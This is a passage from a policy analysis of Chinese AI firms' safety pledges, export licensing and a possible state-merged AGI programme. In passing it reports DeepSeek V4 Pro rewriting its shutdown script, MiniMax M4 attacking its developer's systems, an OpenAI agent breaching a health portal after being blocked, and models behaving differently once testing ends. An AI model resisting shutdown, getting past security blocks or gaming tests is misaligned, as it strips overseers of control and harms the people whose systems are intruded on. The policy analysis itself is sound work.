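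The same account said on 22 October, six days after the rule took effect, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote. If the account is right, the process is fast. The wording also suggests that officials grant these rights, which is closer to approval than to guidance.

The draft is strictest about cyberattacks. It would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry says such tools could be used against China's own infrastructure and that controlling them would help keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that anyone could already download GLM-5.3, a model that finds flaws and builds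 attacks.

It is unclear how officials would treat its successor. If they classify a general-purpose model that writes attack code as a malicious-code technology, the company could not legally publish it for foreigners to download, but if they classify it as an ordinary large model, the company would get a licence almost automatically. That decision could affect the release of dangerous models more than anything in the AIIA pledge.

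Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and the other private signers with strong models therefore receive state guidance on what they build and, since October, have needed a light form of approval for what they publish. Signers that sell face recognition or business software probably still receive only guidance, unless one of the narrower entries on the list covers their products.

### Would Beijing merge the companies?

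China concentrates effort on priority technologies through what officials call the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制). The older whole-nation system produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite by having ministries assign scientists, factories and materials to a single goal. In the new version, which the party has promoted since about 2019, the leadership still chooses the priorities but relies on companies and markets for much of the work. If the goal is to make advanced chips at home, for example, state funds, laboratories and private firms each take on part of it. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the strengths of this system in AI and to focus on applications. The system can work through many competing companies or one central project, so an official who invokes it is not necessarily announcing a merger.

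None of the ownership records, official rules and reported talks described above shows that a merged national AGI project exists. The July meetings were about who abroad could use the companies' models and who could invest in the companies, and the October rules are about exports. A secret project might not appear in such sources, but it would be hard to hide for long because it would need thousands of scarce chips and many well-known researchers, whose employers and colleagues would notice their absence.

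Most people who expect China to merge its AI companies think it would do so in response to the United States. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China's leaders realise that they are behind, nationalise AI research and gather the best researchers and most new chips in one protected zone. An American crash programme would make such a decision more likely, because Chinese leaders might conclude that coming second was too dangerous. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in November 2024. Merging the companies would also let China train a larger model, because it is short of chips and could pool them instead of dividing them among ten rivals.

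Events in 2026 give this view some support. Potkin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most advanced models, and that Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own at about the same time. Two of Potkin's sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model against China. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the AIIA signer 360, said publicly that China needed to develop its own Mythos. Beijing evidently watches American policy closely and sometimes copies it, but the policy it copied was the export control, and in October it used only a mild form of it.

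The opposing view is that China's policy aims mainly to spread AI through the economy and keep several companies in competition. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view. Its targets include more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Cheap open models from rival companies serve that aim better than one secret model would. Competition also spares officials from guessing which company will succeed. DeepSeek was not on the national team, and few officials would have picked it in 2023.

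A merger would also be expensive. About half of Zhipu's shares are of the class that trades in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy them, and DeepSeek's new shareholders include Tencent, Meituan and many manufacturers. Investors who saw the state absorb these companies would be slow to fund the next ones. The government could requisition chips and temporarily reassign engineers without buying out the shareholders, but a company that had lost both wouldn't be worth much to them either.

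The second view fits what the state has done so far, including the October draft. It is weaker as a forecast, because policy made during ordinary competition is a poor guide to what leaders would do if they believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States, for example, did not plan the Manhattan Project until it feared a German bomb. A merger in the next year or so therefore seems unlikely unless the United States starts a crash programme, in which case it seems quite possible.

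Beijing could also avoid choosing between the two. It could put a few hundred researchers and a large share of the best chips into one secret project, and let the companies they came from keep selling chatbots and publishing weaker models.

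## Which promises would survive inside a state-directed programme?

Inside a state-directed programme, Chinese developers would probably keep testing their models and guard them more closely than they do now. Their promises to publish safety rules, involve outsiders and stop when a model is too dangerous would be much less likely to last. A lot depends on how much control the state takes. If it only guided the companies with money and advice, little would change. If officials had to approve each release, they could make it easier to hold back a dangerous model. If the state merged the companies' staff and chips into its own project, most of the promises would lapse, though much of the work behind them might continue.

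### Promises and practices

A promise survives if the company still owes it to somebody who can complain when it is broken, whereas a practice survives as long as people keep doing the work, whoever they do it for. Either can exist without the other. 01.AI is still on the British government's list of Seoul signers, although it seems to have stopped building frontier models. Moonshot had not signed either original pledge when it removed hacking material from a model's training data.

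A merger would produce more such cases. The Seoul Commitments apply to the organisations that signed them, and a new national laboratory would not be one of them. Zhipu could lend the laboratory its best researchers, keep selling weaker models and remain a signatory, because a company without a frontier model has few duties under the commitments. Its former safety testers might run the same tests on a much stronger model at the laboratory, which would have made no commitments itself.

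The table gives a judgement on each promise. Its last two columns separate what a merged programme would still owe outsiders from what its staff would probably still do.

| Promise | What holds it up today | Guidance | Approval | Merger: the promise | Merger: the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt above a threshold | The company's own caution; in DeepSeek's case, a published policy | Weak, because rivals keep releasing | Stronger for releases, no help with development | Lapses | Likely for loss of control, unlikely for useful attack abilities |
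| Publish a safety framework | Foreign scrutiny and the wish to look responsible | Patchy, as now | Companies may report to officials instead | Lapses | Internal rules, if any |
| Test before release | Fear of misuse, chatbot registration, both pledges | Continues | Firmer if officials ask for the results | Lapses | Continues, with more weight on reliability and obedience |
| Outside evaluation | Open weights and paid contracts | Continues | Chinese state bodies gain influence | Lapses | State laboratories with security clearance, at most |
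| Secure models and data | Self-interest and the law | Continues | Somewhat stronger | Secrecy rules replace it | Much stronger for weights, doubtful for users' privacy |
| Safety research | Company staff, universities, open models | Continues | Continues | The duty to share findings lapses | Continues, mostly unpublished |
| Cooperation abroad | Conferences and official encouragement | Continues | Companies need permission more often | Passes to diplomats | Few contacts between engineers |

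### Halting when the customer wants the weapon

Requiring state approval would give the promise not to release a dangerous model some legal force for the first time. Since October 2026, companies have needed approval to publish the weights of models covered by the export rules, and officials could refuse. But officials would be deciding whether to let a technology leave China, so they might block a fairly safe model because it was valuable, or allow a dangerous one because they wanted the world to use Chinese AI.

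A licence could also weaken the company's own caution, because a safety leader who objected to a release would have to explain to colleagues why the ministry's permission was not enough. The Seoul promise covers development as well as release, but an export licence has no bearing on whether the company should have built the model.

A merged programme would almost certainly keep its weights secret, so it would avoid an open release without making any decision about safety. The important question would be whether the programme stopped developing a dangerous model or using it internally.

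In the earlier example, the invented lab's new model writes working attack code for people with little training. That result is a reason for a company to hold the model back, but in a state programme it may be what the military or the intelligence services asked for. The programme would then treat the old threshold for cyberattacks as a target to reach. It would still want to stop criminals from getting the model, but would have much less reason to stop building it.

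Promises about biological weapons are somewhat more likely to survive. A state has less use for a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, and much to fear if someone steals it. The programme might therefore keep strict limits on such help, particularly for staff who don't need it.

Loss of control is different because the military, like a company, has little use for a system that resists being switched off. In tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro resisted by rewriting its shutdown script. A programme that planned to connect such a model to military networks would have a strong reason to set a limit on this behaviour. But it might just stop the model from editing the script, rerun the test and carry on, without investigating why the model had done it. Fear of an American lead would make the programme's leaders more tempted to take this shortcut.

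### Testing behind closed doors

American companies are still private, but their government's growing interest in their models has already made some outside testing secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a June 2026 executive order that set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in attack and defence. Officials also reportedly told CAISI, the American testing body, to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. That pause was short or partial, since CAISI published its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July.

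Safety testing can be useful even when it is secret. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They also worked with Anthropic to develop filters that recognise dangerous nuclear questions. Asia Society reports that other developers are learning the method through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so secrecy didn't prevent a useful safeguard from spreading. But the public has to trust the government and the company about the results, and Anthropic took part voluntarily, which an AI developer inside a state programme could not do.

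China seems less prepared for this kind of testing. According to Asia Society, its technical institutes appear to lack the links with security agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. Their evaluators have also worked less closely with Chinese developers than CAISI's have with American ones. A merger might therefore reduce outside testing of the strongest Chinese models, at least for a while. Private groups such as Concordia AI would probably lose access, and state laboratories would need time to get clearances and secure computers.

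Foreign testing would suffer most. CAISI and the British and Japanese institutes have all examined Chinese models, and they could do so without the developers' help whenever the weights were public. A secret programme would leave them no weights to download. Independent research inside China would also become harder. Thorbecke describes how a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the building blocks of losing human control were already present and measurable. Those researchers could keep studying the older public models, but their results would become less relevant as the secret models improved.

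### Reporting only to the ministry

A company in a classified project could easily justify publishing very little. It could claim that nearly all the details of its work fell under the Seoul text's exception for those that would increase risk, and share them only with its home government. Showing its framework only to officials would still break the promise to publish one, but China's laws on state secrets would give the company a compelling excuse.

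The AIIA Commitments are the weaker pledge, but they might last longer on paper because their main reader, CAICT, is a ministry's research institute and so already part of the state. The signers already answer to CAICT and could go on sending it descriptions of their teams and tests. But CAICT would not automatically have clearance to see a military project, so the reports might cover only the companies' ordinary products.

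### The case that the pledges would lapse

The simplest argument that the promises would lapse is that companies would no longer make the decisions they cover. If a state committee chose what to train and where to use it, Zhipu's promise to halt would concern a decision it no longer controlled. This argument is convincing for a merger but much less so for an approval system, because a company that needs permission to publish can still decide not to apply. Even in a merger, the committee would need technical advice, and much of it would come from the people who had run safety work at the companies.

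Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the companies keep their promises. Anyone can tell that Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline because no published framework can be found. Nobody outside a secret programme would know that it had skipped a test or raised a limit. This is the strongest part of the case. It applies fully to the promises to publish and to involve outsiders, which mainly serve to let outsiders see what a company is doing. It applies less to testing and security, which are useful to a programme even in secret.

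Reputation has so far given companies little reason to keep their pledges. Zhipu's stock market value rose steeply while it had no framework. Those who expect the pledges to lapse can argue that reputation would stop mattering in a national programme, which has no foreign customers to reassure and sells no shares in Hong Kong, but the loss would be small. The Chinese state also has its own reputation to protect, since Xi Jinping has repeatedly told foreign audiences that AI must stay under human control. An accident in a state laboratory would embarrass him in a way that one at a start-up would not.

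Finally, the most likely reason for China to merge its developers would be fear of losing a race to the United States. Its leaders would have staked scarce chips and their own prestige on the result, and a safety team that asked for a three-month pause would be asking them to risk coming second.

But a merger would also end the race inside China. A single programme could delay a model without the risk of losing users to a domestic rival, which is one of the main pressures against caution today. Whether the programme was more careful overall would depend on how far along its leaders believed the Americans were. They might well overestimate their rival's progress, as governments in arms races often do.

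### The case that the work would continue

People who expect more continuity point to the party's interest in control. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they threaten the party's hold on power, even though its officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. The official frameworks and planned legislation on AI are consistent with this, as is Chinese regulators' long experience in making chatbots avoid forbidden subjects.

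Officials who want control may still fail to achieve it, however. They can act only on problems they learn about, and engineers in a prestigious state project have good reasons to report success. Officials could also mistake political obedience for safety, though a model that never criticises the party may still deceive its testers or copy itself without being told to. The party also has a much stronger interest in preventing dangers to itself than dangers to foreigners, and a model that attacks other countries' computers on command is under control in the sense that matters to Beijing.

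The case that the infrastructure security promises would survive is stronger. A state programme would treat its weights as secrets, and would probably keep them on isolated machines run by vetted staff. The AIIA promises to control access, simulate attacks and prepare for incidents would become ordinary security rules, with punishments for breaking them. Some of these measures might also help contain a model that attacks its developer's own systems, as MiniMax's M4 did.

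Most security rules would be designed to stop foreign spies, not a model that already has permission to use the system. They would also do little to protect ordinary users. The AIIA signers promised to encrypt operational data and limit who can see it, but a state agency that wanted the data for training or surveillance could give itself access.

Trained people and test methods would also outlast the signed commitments. If the state moved DeepSeek's and MiniMax's engineers into one building, the companies' safety staff could bring their test sets and start work in the first week.

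Safety staff might have less authority inside a state-directed programme than they had before. The programme would have to recreate the separation that DeepSeek requires between evaluating models and releasing them. The easiest way to slow safety work is to move the people who do it to more urgent tasks, and a merged programme short of good engineers would have many of those. The staff who moved would keep their skills but might not have time to use them on safety.

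### Zhou Enlai's sixteen characters

China's nuclear weapons programme is a rough test of whether careful practice can survive without a public promise. In November 1962 the leadership created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to direct the work, with authority over the ministries involved. In the mid-1960s Zhou gave the people preparing the tests a sixteen-character rule, 严肃认真、周到细致、稳妥可靠、万无一失, which means roughly "serious and conscientious, thorough and careful, steady and reliable, with no chance of failure". The rule was not a commitment to anyone outside the state, and the public learned of the first bomb only after it exploded on 16 October 1964.

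According to official Chinese accounts, people took the rule seriously and repeatedly checked equipment and procedures. In October 1966 the programme fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over inhabited land in north-west China, but only after trial flights without the nuclear charge. Official historians celebrating the programme had little reason to record shortcuts, so their accounts are better evidence of what Zhou demanded than of what every engineer did. China's space programme still quotes the rule.

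Careful testing lasted in China's nuclear weapons programme because it served the programme's own goal. A failed test would have wasted scarce material and humiliated the leadership. People downwind had less protection, as China kept testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere until 1980. An AI programme might follow the same pattern, testing carefully whether a model works and follows instructions but taking much less care over outsiders it might harm.

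The practice also depended on Zhou personally. In June 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of China's leading experts on missile materials. Zhou then ordered protection for key scientists, whom the rule alone had not kept safe. The comparison is also inexact. A bomb test usually gives a clear result, but a model can detect that it is being tested, pass every test and behave differently afterwards, and checking the equipment twice does little to guard against that.

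So the nuclear programme supports the distinction between promise and practice, but only for practices the state needs for its own success. It had no real equivalent of halting or outside evaluation.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

If the state took over the decisions, the most relevant promises would be those it made to other states. The United States and China have begun to make such promises, but so far these are very general.

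The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it, without institutions that had technical skill and authority over frontier models.

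Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

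In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the governments to use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The first is close to what the companies pledged. But sharing advice about tests is a much smaller step than agreeing to run them, and neither government has proposed a test result that would stop a release.

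Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Thorbecke reports that China's official account included only one line on AI, which said the two countries should communicate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not describe any. On the same day he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

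Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, in an interview reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in several ways, saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that use AI, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

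The first of these promises would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the third would let a commander order an attack and leave every later choice to the machines. The line in China's account does not mention military decisions, so what we know of the agreement's wording depends on Bessent's memory. The agreement is still broader than the Lima promise of human control, which applied only to nuclear weapons.

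A recent American mistake shows why human involvement is worth having. Chinese state television's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) relays a CNN report that an AI chatbot led US intelligence to misidentify a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces had begun preparing to board when an officer looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that an analyst had used AI to produce it. State television has an obvious interest in American failures, but the story came from CNN. A person did catch the error, though only just in time and after others had passed it on without noticing, and Bessent's rule would have been satisfied even if no one had caught it.

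It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Another chance may come in December, when Trump and Xi are expected at the G20 summit in Miami, but other disputes may be more pressing by then. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new American limits on AI chips could strain relations.

### Who in China could carry out an agreement?

Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning the people who know how to test a model usually cannot give orders about it. In China, the gap would affect almost any agreement on advanced AI. The table draws mainly on Asia Society's description of the Chinese bodies.

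| Chinese body | What it has authority over | What it can do technically |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Chatbot registration, online content, data security | Content and network security; not built to assess frontier risks |
| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Tests models through CAICT |
| State planning agency | Investment, computing infrastructure; can overrule the commerce ministry in sensitive cases | Little work on model safety |
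| Commerce ministry | Export controls and trade measures | No known testing role |
| Foreign ministry | International negotiations | Relies on outside experts |
| Ministries of state security and public security | Intelligence, cybercrime, protection of networks | Strong on cybersecurity |
| The military | Its own weapons and operations | Cyber skills and units that watch for useful commercial AI |
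| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | None over companies | Among the best Chinese testers of severe risks |

Trade officials seem to be handling the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first talks on AI during their regular trade consultations, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Two weeks later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and who would attend. Its spokeswoman referred the question to the "responsible department" without naming it (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026). Bessent leads the trade talks for the United States, and his department has little experience with AI.

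This arrangement could work for a promise about exports or releases. The commerce ministry already runs the new licensing system, so it could refuse a licence for a model that crossed an agreed limit, but it would need another body to measure the model. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could do that. Both belong to CnAISDA, a network whose founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic risks, as AI Frontiers reported. But in October 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, so its members would have to do the work themselves.

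American rules complicate such cooperation. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. The listing restricts trade with the academy but doesn't forbid scientists from talking to it. AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage contact anyway, because it is unclear when a technical conversation counts as a transfer of technology.

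The commerce ministry would have no power over the military agreement that Bessent described. The armed forces answer to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and neither trade officials nor diplomats can inspect military systems. Since 2018 the commission has had groups in several cities that look for useful commercial technology and pass it to military users. A company's model could therefore reach the armed forces without passing through any body that takes part in the dialogue.

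Xi could order all these institutions to cooperate, so it matters what information reaches him. Asia Society points to Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who also helps oversee the internet regulator. Warnings that come through the regulator are therefore likely to reach Xi quickly, while an alarming test result from a university laboratory would take longer.

A merger might narrow the gap, because the state would need to put testers and decision-makers in the same organisation. It might also make the problem worse by making one ambitious official responsible for both the programme's speed and its safety.

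### Could promises between states replace those of companies?

In a merged programme, only the state could promise to stop, because the decision would belong to the state. Breaking a promise to another government would also be riskier than breaking one to journalists and researchers. The United States could use its intelligence services to look for violations, and could respond with sanctions, chip controls or a faster programme of its own.

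The present statements are too limited to secure the companies' promises, because they set no risk thresholds and impose no duty to test, publish or halt. Of the seven promises in the first table, they directly address only international cooperation and mention testing briefly. The military rule covers how armies use AI, not whether a laboratory should build a particular model.

A stronger agreement would need verification, which mutual suspicion makes difficult for both governments to allow. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers ask for access to the models whose safety they are supposed to assess, which Washington can easily read as an attempt to get American technology. Beijing would be just as suspicious of American inspectors. Open weights partly solve this problem today, because foreigners can test many Chinese models without asking. A secret programme would end that access just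 when an agreement between states became most necessary.

Asia Society expects the process between the United States and China to take at least one or two years and to produce technical exchanges and small confidence-building steps instead of a single treaty. It thinks weapons of mass destruction could be the easiest starting point, since neither country wants others to be able to build them. Cyberattacks would be harder because the United States accuses China of targeting its infrastructure. Yet Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have all withheld something because of the risk of attacks on computers or encryption. An agreement that began with biological weapons would not replace those precautions if the companies dropped them.

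China is also building a wider forum. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Ma describes as a body for promoting cooperation and global governance. It could help spread testing methods, but it is unlikely to produce limits that bind both China and the United States, because Trump opposes global rules.

Even good agreements between states, such as the new incident channel, would depend on what people did inside the laboratories. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health data portal after security measures had blocked it, and OpenAI apologised publicly only on 28 September. A hotline between presidents would not have made the company tell its own government sooner. For the channel to work, someone in a Chinese laboratory has to notice that a model has escaped its limits, record it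 and tell a superior who would rather not hear it. The AIIA signers promised part of this when they agreed to monitor risks and prepare for emergencies, and a state programme would need the same people to do these things.
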